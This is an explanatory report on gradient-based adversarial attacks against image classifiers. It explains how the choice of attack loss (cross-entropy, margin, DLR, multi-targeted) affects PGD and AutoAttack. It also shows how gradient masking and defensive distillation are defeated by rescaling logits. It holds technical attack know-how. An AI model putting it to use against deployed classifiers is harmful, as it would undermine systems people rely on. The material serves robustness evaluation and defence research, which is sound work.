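# Choosing or hiding the loss function as a defence against gradient-based adversarial attacks

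## What does a gradient-based attack need, and which losses are involved?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. A person sees no difference, but GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, labelled the new image a gibbon with high confidence. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces adversarial examples against linear spam filters back to 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found that gradient optimisation produces them for neural networks too.

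In a gradient-based attack, the attacker chooses a loss, a number that should rise as the model comes closer to a mistake, and uses its gradient with respect to the input to find small input changes that raise it. The attacker also needs a limit on how far the input may move, which is part of the rules. A defender might hope to interfere with the loss and its gradient, either by training the model with an unusual loss function or by hiding information about the loss.

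### Scores, losses and the perturbation budget

The limit on the change is called the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. For images, researchers most often apply it to each pixel: the attacker may not change any pixel by more than $\epsilon$ (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, the usual budget is 8 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. Real attackers face no such rule, and Carlini and colleagues call the setting highly limited, but they defend it by arguing that a model that fails under these small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

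A classifier computes one score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and predicts the class with the highest. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This report uses two functions of these scores, the cross-entropy and the margin. For an input whose true class is $y$, the cross-entropy is $-\ln p_y$, which is near zero when the model gives the true class a probability near one and grows as that probability falls. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, $z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j$. The prediction is correct when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative.

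If a classifier gives three classes logits of 4, 2 and 1, and the first class is the true one, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The cross-entropy is 0.17 and the margin is 2.

### FGSM and PGD

The simplest gradient-based attack takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

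Here $x$ is the input, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains one derivative per pixel. The attacker uses only the sign of each derivative and changes every pixel's value by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss.

Such a crude step works because images have many pixels. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. This effect grows with $n$ while the budget per pixel stays fixed, so many invisible changes can add up in a large image. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are linear enough for the same thing to happen. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. However,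 FGSM assumes that the gradient at one point holds across the whole budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed for speed, not to produce the best possible attack.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with many small ones, and measures the gradient afresh each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

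$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the budget to the nearest permitted value.

Suppose a pixel had the value 100 in the original image, and earlier steps have raised it to 107. The budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The attacker feeds the current image through the network, reads the logits and computes the loss. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients used in training, then works back from the loss through the layers to the pixels. If the derivative for this pixel is positive, the step raises it to 109. That is 9 away from the original value, so the projection sets it to 108. The attacker updates all the other pixels in the same pass, then repeats the process with the new image.

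The step uses only the sign of each derivative, so a derivative of one millionth moves a pixel as far as a derivative of ten, and a small gradient does not in itself hinder the attack. A gradient of exactly zero does, because the sign of zero is zero and the pixel stays where it is. Cross-entropy gradients can shrink until a computer rounds them to zero. A gradient that points the wrong way also hinders the attack.

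PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and careful attackers restart it several times. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses. They measured cross-entropy, so the result is evidence about how well PGD maximises that loss, but doesn't settle whether it is the right loss to maximise.

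Researchers report the outcome of an attack as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly afterwards. This is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the worst permitted inputs, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist within the budget. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between its loss on the worst permitted inputs and its loss on the inputs that the attack finds. One ImageNet defence that filtered noise out of images had 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its designers had used, and 0% under the attack that Uesato and colleagues ran.

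### Training loss, attack loss and misclassification

In this field, "loss" can mean three different quantities, and most confusion about loss-based defences comes from failing to distinguish them.

The developer adjusts the weights to minimise the training loss, with the data held fixed. The attacker adjusts the input to maximise the attack loss, with the weights held fixed. The attacker's actual goal is misclassification, which takes only two values, 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for an error.

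A gradient-based attack needs a smooth loss as a substitute for misclassification. As the input changes, misclassification stays at 0 until the input crosses the boundary between two classes, then jumps to 1. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a PGD step would leave the image unchanged. The developer needs a smooth loss for the same reason when training the weights. Many people use cross-entropy for both purposes.

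*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows why using cross-entropy suits the developer better than the attacker. Up to a constant factor, cross-entropy is an upper bound on misclassification, so a developer who lowers it also limits the error, but an attacker who raises it doesn't guarantee more errors.

A correct prediction can have a higher cross-entropy than an error. Suppose the first of three classes is the true one. The logits 1, 0.9 and 0.9 give a correct prediction with a cross-entropy of 1.03, while the logits 2.5, 2.6 and 0 give an error with a cross-entropy of 0.78. An attacker who ranks the two inputs by cross-entropy would choose the first, even though the model classifies it correctly. In general, an error can occur at any cross-entropy above $\ln 2$, or 0.69. A correct prediction among $K$ classes can have a cross-entropy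 of up to $\ln K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand, so only a value above $\ln K$ guarantees an error.

The margin has no such ambiguous range, because its sign shows whether the image is misclassified. Robey and colleagues proved that an attacker who finds the lowest margin within the budget for an image has an adversarial example if that margin is negative, and that none exists if it is positive. The theorem assumes a perfect search, which PGD does not provide. *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search* (Xia, Li and Li, 2021) divides an attack's shortfall into two parts: the error from a substitute loss whose maximum is in the wrong place, and the error from a search that doesn't reach that maximum. The choice of attack loss affects both.

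The attacker is free to make this choice. By the chain rule, the gradient that PGD follows is a product:

$$\nabla_x L = J(x)^\top \, \nabla_z L$$

The matrix $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels and depends only on the network and the input. The factor $\nabla_z L$ depends on the attack loss. For cross-entropy, it equals $p_y - 1$ at the true class and $p_i$ at every other class. For the negative of the margin, it is $-1$ at the true class, $+1$ at the strongest rival and zero elsewhere. The training loss does not appear in the product. It influenced $J(x)$ by shaping the weights, but the attacker does not need it once the network is trained.

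In practice, attackers build the loss to fit the target. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call defining an appropriate loss the key component of any adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. *MOS-Attack* (2025) optimises several substitute losses together. When existing substitutes do not fit, researchers write new ones. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) studies networks in which one node, such as an account, can have several labels at once, whereas the usual losses assume that exactly one class is correct. The paper's attack loss passes each logit, with its sign set by the true label, through a curve that flattens at both ends. Labels the model gets confidently right or confidently wrong therefore contribute almost nothing to the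 gradient, and the attack concentrates its budget on labels it can still flip.

### What the attacker can observe

How much of this an attacker can compute depends on their access to the model. The table below lists the situations that *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and NIST both distinguish, with "label-only" in place of their term "decision-based".

| Access | What the attacker obtains | What this reveals about a loss |
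|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture and weights | The value and exact gradient of any loss built from the logits |
| Score-based | Probabilities or logits for each query | The value of the loss at each query, but no gradient |
| Label-only | The predicted class for each query | Whether the input is misclassified, and nothing else |
| None | No answers from the target | Nothing; the attacker computes a loss on another model |

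An attacker with score-based access, who receives the full list of probabilities, can calculate the margin as well as the cross-entropy. Softmax discards only a constant common to all logits, so the difference of two log-probabilities, $\ln p_y - \ln p_j$, equals the difference of the logits, $z_y - z_j$. The attacker does not receive the gradient but can estimate it from queries. Uesato and colleagues add a random pattern of small positive and negative changes to the image and query the model, then subtract the same pattern from the original image and query again. The difference in loss measures the slope in that direction, and averaging over many patterns gives a usable gradient.

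An attacker who sees only the model's predicted labels can compute only a step-function loss. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) showed that this can be enough. Its Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and takes random steps towards the original image, keeping only those that leave the result misclassified. It uses neither a smooth loss nor a gradient. On three ImageNet networks, its final changes to the original images were comparable in size to those found by leading white-box attacks. The Boundary Attack needs many queries, although according to NIST recent label-only and score-based methods typically need fewer than a thousand.

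An attacker with no access to the target model can still compute adversarial examples on a different model and try them on the target. This transfer attack works because models trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes. An attacker who can query the target may train a substitute that imitates it.

### Gradient masking

Some models defeat PGD without being robust. Adversarial examples exist, but the models' gradients do not lead to them, a condition called gradient masking. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Its example was a defender who replaces the neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example and has no gradient.

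Two posts from February 2017 made the idea widely known: Goodfellow and Papernot's *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* and then OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, which repeats much of the same text. They describe a classifier that reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the picture changes those numbers slightly, and an attacker can follow the change towards "cat". If the classifier reports only the most likely class, a tiny change to the picture no longer changes the output, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But the model still mistakes the same pictures for cats. In the words of the posts, "we have just given the attacker fewer clues". The attacker can train a smooth model, attack that, and use the resulting pictures against the original classifier.

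The posts also said that adversarial training, or training on the perturbed inputs that an attack generates, masks gradients by accident. This was true of the one-step version then in common use. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested the version that trains against PGD, where the weights minimise a loss that the attack maximises, and concluded that it does not rely on masking. The paper also introduced a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for defences whose design necessarily causes masking, which excludes models that only develop it during training.

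Gradient masking remains common. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes it in networks compressed by rounding their numbers to a few levels. The derivative of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so a plain gradient attack stalls, but adversarial examples made on the uncompressed model still fool the compressed one. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds that no single procedure yet handles masking across all kinds of systems.

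### Four defences that act on the loss

A defender can exploit the attacker's dependence on a loss in several ways. One is to train the model until the loss barely changes near each training input, so that the attacker's gradients are close to zero. Another is to replace cross-entropy with a different training loss, in the hope that the resulting weights are harder to attack. A third is to keep the training loss secret and count on attackers to optimise the wrong function.

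The remaining option is to alter or limit the model's answers, which can only work against people who lack the weights. *The best defense is a good offense* (Kilcher and Hofmann, 2017) proposes returning slightly false probabilities to every query, chosen so that ordinary users notice nothing but an attacker cannot train a working substitute from the answers. A stricter service returns only the label, which is the "most likely class" mode of the 2017 thought experiment.

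## Why does the choice of loss change how strong an attack is?

Cross-entropy is the usual attack loss, and its main weakness lies in its gradient. Written in terms of the logits, the cross-entropy of an input with true class $y$ is

$$-\ln p_y = -z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of $-z_y$ with respect to the pixels is $-\nabla_x z_y$. The derivative of the logarithm is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. Collecting the terms for the true class gives

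$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

The probabilities add up to one, so $1 - p_y$ equals the sum of the others, and the gradient is also

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

Each $\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$ points in the direction that increases the logit of wrong class $i$ fastest relative to that of the true class $y$. The cross-entropy gradient is the sum of these vectors, each weighted by the probability $p_i$. As $p_y$ approaches 1, the other probabilities approach 0, so the gradient shrinks towards zero.

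### When the gradient rounds to zero

A tiny gradient doesn't show that a network is robust, because a network can become more confident without changing its decisions. Suppose a network gives three classes the logits 10, 2 and 0, and the first class is correct. The wrong classes then have probabilities of about 0.00034 and 0.000045, which a computer can easily store.

Multiplying all the logits by 20 gives 200, 40 and 0. The network still makes the same decision on every input, so the same adversarial examples exist. But the wrong classes now have probabilities of about $3 \times 10^{-70}$ and $10^{-87}$, while the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$. The computer therefore stores both probabilities as zero, and the cross-entropy gradient becomes exactly zero.

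Yu and Xu calculate in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero once the gap between the two highest logits passes about 103 in 32-bit arithmetic, or 744 in 64-bit. Rounding can distort the gradient's direction at smaller gaps. At a gap of about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the true class's probability, $p_y$, to 1. Software that computes $p_y - 1$ directly then loses the term that lowers the true logit and keeps only the terms that raise the other logits.

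Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published network that Atzmon and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10 a year earlier. When Croce and Hein ran PGD on cross-entropy, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. They then divided the logits by constants of up to 1,000, which doesn't change the network's predictions, and the same attack estimated its robustness much more accurately. Yu and Xu later found gaps in the thousands between the network's two highest logits.

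In a separate comparison, Croce and Hein attacked this network with an improved version of PGD. The attack barely worked with cross-entropy, lowering accuracy from 81.30% on unaltered images to 79.67%. With a loss called targeted DLR, defined below, robust accuracy fell to 41.16%. Atzmon and colleagues had already reported a similar robust accuracy of 43.17%.

Cross-entropy also works on this network if the attacker rescales the logits. Yu and Xu divided each image's logits by the gap between the highest two before computing cross-entropy. This lowered robust accuracy from 79.12% to 40.06% without changing the network's weights.

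### When the size of the gradient matters

The standard PGD attack uses only the sign of each derivative, so the gradient's size makes no difference unless it rounds to zero. Size does matter if the attacker uses the derivatives themselves instead of their signs.

Tramèr and colleagues found such a case when they examined a detector of adversarial examples by Hu and colleagues (2019). In the original evaluation, PGD with a budget of 0.1 succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with a margin-based loss. These success rates normally differ by a few percentage points, so Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that the attack did not take the sign of the gradient.

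The cross-entropy gradient can have a length of $10^{-5}$ or less where a network is confident, and up to 1 where the top two classes are almost equally likely. Without the sign operation, steps along this gradient therefore hardly move a confidently classified image. The length of the margin's gradient tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten. The gap between 8.5% and 32% came largely from the missing sign operation, so it is not a fair measure of how much better the margin is as an attack loss. Hu and colleagues said they had intended to leave the sign out. The omission may also have weakened their defence, because their detector used the number of steps this attack took to estimate how far an input was from a class boundary.

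Gradient size also matters when an attacker tries to keep the change small. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner looked for the smallest change that would make a network predict a chosen wrong class. Their attack minimises

$$\mathrm{distance}(x, x') + c \cdot f(x')$$

where $f$ is an objective that reaches zero or below when the network predicts the chosen class, and $c$ is a constant. The attack was meant to break defensive distillation, a defence that shrinks the cross-entropy gradient. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for $f$ on 1,000 random MNIST cases, with 10,000 optimisation steps for each value of $c$ they tried.

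When Carlini and Wagner picked the target class at random, the best objective, which was based on the margin between logits, succeeded every time with an average distance of 3.47. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but with an average distance of 4.35. Three objectives built directly on probabilities succeeded in only 44% to 55% of cases. Carlini and Wagner called cross-entropy the worst performer, which fits the distances but not the success rates.

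Their explanation is that the target's logit rises almost in a straight line along the path from an image to its adversarial example, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. They measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the adversarial example. A constant $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end. As a result, the search moves quickly towards the target class and does little to keep the distance small.

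*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) supports the preference for logits. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image against two small CIFAR-10 networks when its objective used logits. The paper warns that the attack can stall when the objective uses softmax outputs or cross-entropy.

### Margin, DLR and multi-targeted losses

The margin loss, often called the Carlini-Wagner loss, is the margin with its sign reversed:

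$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss contains no exponentials, so multiplying the logits by 20 makes its gradient 20 times longer without changing the gradient's direction. However, the loss value depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could in principle cause gradient masking here too.

They removed this dependence with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR:

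$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{L_{\text{margin}}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ is the highest logit and $z_{(3)}$ the third highest. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, and adding a constant changes neither, so the loss stays the same. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because using the second-highest would make the fraction equal −1 for every correct prediction, and the gradient would be zero. DLR lies between −1 and 0 when the prediction is correct and is positive when it is wrong.

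Neither loss settles which wrong class the attacker should aim for. The margin loss always raises the rival that is strongest at the current image, but that rival may be unable to overtake the true class within the budget. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, proposed running PGD once for each wrong class $t$, with the loss

$$L_t = z_t - z_y$$

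An example with a single-number input and three classes shows the benefit of the multi-targeted attack. Moving the input to the right raises the score of one wrong class, but never enough to cause an error, while moving it to the left raises the other wrong class's score above that of the true class. PGD on the margin loss moves in whichever direction its random starting point favours, so it has a 50% chance of finding the error in one run and a 75% chance in two. Two runs of the multi-targeted attack, one for each wrong class, always find it.

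Gowal and colleagues proved that one run per wrong class finds the best possible attack if the classifier is linear and the permitted inputs form a convex set. Each logit difference increases in a constant direction, so the starting point does not matter. In a million trials on random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two runs succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that had an adversarial example.

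The proof does not extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues constructed examples in which ordinary PGD does better. The multi-targeted attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 88.36%, but a carefully tuned PGD attack without targets reduced it to 88.21%. On their CIFAR-10 network, the multi-targeted attack reduced accuracy to 44.03%, the best result on the public leaderboard at the time.

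The table returns to the example of the three logits and shows what happens to each loss when they grow 20 times larger.

| Attack loss | Value at (10, 2, 0) | Value at (200, 40, 0) | Gradient after scaling, in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.00038 | 0 | Exactly zero |
| Margin loss | −8 | −160 | Same direction |
| DLR | −0.8 | −0.8 | Same direction and size |
| Multi-targeted, aimed at the third class | −10 | −200 | Same direction |

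### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein tested how much the loss matters in practice by attacking 43 published networks with each of three losses. They used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The step size starts at twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves it and returns to the best image found so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR.

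A minority of the networks account for most of this difference. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy was a stronger attack loss than untargeted DLR, with robust accuracy at 44.75% under cross-entropy and 46.03% under DLR. But one network, trained with the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss instead of cross-entropy, had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under a cross-entropy attack and 0% under targeted DLR.

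Croce and Hein concluded that an evaluation should not depend on a single attack, and combined four into AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD on targeted DLR, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. This version replaces the strongest rival in the numerator with the target class, and averages the third- and fourth-highest logits in the denominator.
- FAB, an attack that uses logit gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
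- Square Attack, a score-based attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs no gradient, and AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

In AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components. For all but one, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight.

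The four attacks fail on different networks. Targeted DLR was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, but cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind, Square Attack 70 and FAB 59. In a network by Xiao and colleagues, small changes to the input cause sudden jumps in the output. FAB found no adversarial examples for this network, while Square Attack cut its accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

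Accuracy under the combined attacks is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The four attacks together left this network with 18.50% accuracy, but a longer run of Square Attack on 500 images reduced it to 8.0%.

Croce and Hein kept cross-entropy because it has an advantage against networks with random components. Such a network may classify the same image differently each time, so an image just across the boundary may not stay misclassified. Maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the true class's probability after the first error. In their tests of randomised defences, the attack using cross-entropy was the best individual attack.

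### Losses that reward the wrong outcome

AutoAttack's losses are designed for cases where the attacker succeeds as soon as a wrong class has the highest logit. Some defences also reject suspicious inputs, so the attacker must write a new loss, which may reward something other than success. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent. Even if the attacker finds its maximum, the defence may handle that input correctly. Cross-entropy has this flaw in a mild form, since a correct prediction can have a higher cross-entropy than an incorrect one.

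They found a worse case in a defence by Yin and colleagues (2020), which trains a separate detector for each class. One version of the defence predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the input if that score is low. In the original evaluation, the attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes, $\max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$, where $h_i$ is the score from detector $i$.

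Suppose the true class scores 3 and its two rivals score 1 and 0. If the attacker finds an image with scores of 8, 6 and 5, the loss, which here equals the top rival's score, has risen from 1 to 6. But the defence still predicts the true class, and with a higher score than before. The loss has no term for the true class, so an attack can raise it without making a rival outscore that class.

Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class $t$ and maximised $h_t - \max_{i \neq t} h_i$ until the target had the highest score. Then they raised the target's score further so that the defence would accept the image. With the rejection threshold set to reject 5% of normal inputs, trying every target in turn reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is lower than adversarial training with PGD achieves alone.

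Another version of the defence predicted a class with an ordinary classifier, then used only the detector for that class. An attack with the original loss could therefore use its budget to raise the score of a detector that the defence would not use. A loss aimed at the relevant detector reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

### Imbalanced gradients

A consistent loss can still send PGD in a bad direction. One part of the margin loss's gradient raises the strongest rival's logit, and the other lowers the true class's. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studied cases in which the two parts point in different directions and one is much larger.

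In their simplest example, the input is a single number that starts at 0 and may move by up to 2 in either direction. The true class's logit falls steeply as the input increases, so PGD increases the input. But the rival class's logit falls too, and the prediction is still correct at +2. The model misclassifies the input at −2, which PGD would have found by maximising the rival class's logit alone.

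Ma and colleagues built an attack around this observation. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, the attack either raises the rival's logit or lowers the true class's, alternating between the two on successive restarts. It uses the full margin loss for the remaining 80. They compared it with four existing untargeted attacks on 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. On six of the networks, it reduced robust accuracy by over two percentage points more than the best of the four did. The largest such drop was from 46.32% to 39.91%.

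Multi-targeted attacks already avoid most of the problem of imbalanced gradients. When Ma and colleagues aimed both their attack and DLR at every wrong class in turn, their attack was at most 0.27 points better on 14 of the networks, and its largest advantage on any network was 1.52 points. Imbalanced gradients therefore matter most for single untargeted attacks.

Label smoothing, a common training technique, produces the imbalance. It trains a network to give some probability to the wrong classes instead of giving it all to the true class. This encourages equal logits for the wrong classes and, according to Ma and colleagues, flattens their gradients, so the true class's gradient dominates.

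To check, they trained networks with and without label smoothing. For an ordinary network, smoothing raised robust accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, but their own attack reduced both versions to 0%. For an adversarially trained network, smoothing appeared to raise robust accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but under their attack it was 44.70% without smoothing and 44.54% with it.

### Combining losses

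No single loss works best against every network, so an attacker can use more than one in a single run. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) divided 100 PGD steps between losses, starting each stage from the image the previous stage produced. They tested 25 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

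On all 25 networks, attacks that switched from cross-entropy to the margin loss or DLR were stronger than attacks that used either loss alone. On one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 52.24% under cross-entropy and 52.59% under the margin loss, but 50.29% when the attack switched from cross-entropy to the margin loss halfway through. Switching from the margin loss to DLR made the attack barely stronger, which Antoniou and colleagues attribute to the similarity of the two formulas. They also found that the search moved farther after the loss changed, which may help it leave an unproductive region.

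The rescaled cross-entropy of Yu and Xu achieves a similar gain with one formula. It outperformed plain cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on every network they tested. For a CIFAR-10 network from a public robustness library, robust accuracy was 51.56% under attack with plain cross-entropy, 52.07% with the margin loss and 49.84% with the rescaled version. The lowest known robust accuracy for this network was 49.25%, which came from a combination of attacks with at least 4,900 steps.

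Yu and Xu attribute much of this improvement to smaller rounding errors, but one of their experiments counts against that explanation. They fixed the gap between the two highest logits at various sizes. The attack worked best at a gap of about 1 and grew weaker as the gap approached zero, and this pattern was similar in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. If rounding errors caused the weakness at small gaps, 64-bit arithmetic should have largely removed it.

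The formula for the cross-entropy gradient suggests another explanation. Rescaling the logits changes the proportions $p_i$ in which the attack mixes the directions towards the wrong classes. With a very large gap and exact arithmetic, nearly all the weight goes to the wrong class with the largest logit, as in the margin loss. With a gap near zero, the weight is spread almost evenly over all the wrong classes, including those the attack cannot reach. A gap of 1 gives more weight to the wrong classes with the largest logits without ignoring the rest. This would also explain why Antoniou and colleagues gained from pairing cross-entropy with the margin loss, but not from pairing the margin loss with DLR, since both of those focus on the wrong class with the largest logit.

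## Can a defender stop attacks by driving the loss gradient to zero?

A defender can hinder the attacker by making the logits so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Defensive distillation is the best-known defence that works this way, although its inventors explained its success differently.

### How defensive distillation works

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network: a smaller network trains on the probabilities that the large one predicts, instead of on the original labels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, gave both networks the same architecture and used the procedure as a defence. It relies on a softmax with an extra constant, the temperature $T$:

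$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at $T = 1$, but 0.339, 0.332 and 0.329 at $T = 100$. The defender takes four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities, known as soft labels.
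3. Train a new network, the student, on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the student's temperature to 1 and put it into use.

Training at a high temperature makes the logits grow roughly in proportion to $T$. At $T = 100$, for example, a network needs logits of 400, 200 and 100 to give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The last step resets the temperature to 1, so the softmax no longer divides these logits by 100. The second class's probability then falls to about $10^{-87}$ and rounds to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient vanishes while the predicted class stays the same.

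Papernot and colleagues credited the soft labels instead. A teacher might give a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", which shows that the two digits look alike. The researchers expected this information to make the student less sensitive to small changes in the input. They also calculated that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks the derivatives of the probabilities, and they expected the weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the reset. But the logits grow during training, which offsets the division by $T$.

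Papernot and colleagues tested distillation against the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which picks a few input values, up to 112 in their tests, and changes each by a large amount until the network predicts a chosen class. They reported that distillation at $T = 100$ cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than 1.4 percentage points at any temperature they tried. The average gradient was smaller than $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with eight images without distillation.

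*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) added a test with FGSM. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, distillation cut FGSM's success rate from 88.03% to under 1.5%. Neither attack took account of the defence. The 2015 paper argued that it was unclear how an attacker who knew about distillation could use that knowledge.

### Rescaling the logits or attacking them directly

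In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the logits on MNIST summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$. They therefore divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax, which restored the gradient, and made two small changes to how JSMA selects pixels.

The modified attack produced the chosen class for 96.4% of images on the distilled network and changed 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation made the network harder to attack.

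Simply switching JSMA from probabilities to logits does not work, because JSMA gives every logit equal importance. It may reject a useful pixel because changing it would also raise a logit from −100 to −90, which has practically no effect on the probabilities. Distillation magnifies all logit changes, including these irrelevant ones.

A better attack objective avoids the zero gradient without any rescaling. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that its margin-based attack succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image against networks distilled at $T = 100$. With random target classes, distillation raised the average distance to the adversarial example from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that distillation adds almost no value, although the CIFAR-10 distance nearly doubled.

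Carlini and Wagner also repeated the original temperature experiment on MNIST. JSMA's success rate fell as the temperature rose from 1 to 100, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. With the margin-based attack, the correlation between temperature and the distance from the original inputs to the adversarial examples was −0.05, so raising the temperature had weakened JSMA without moving the adversarial examples farther away.

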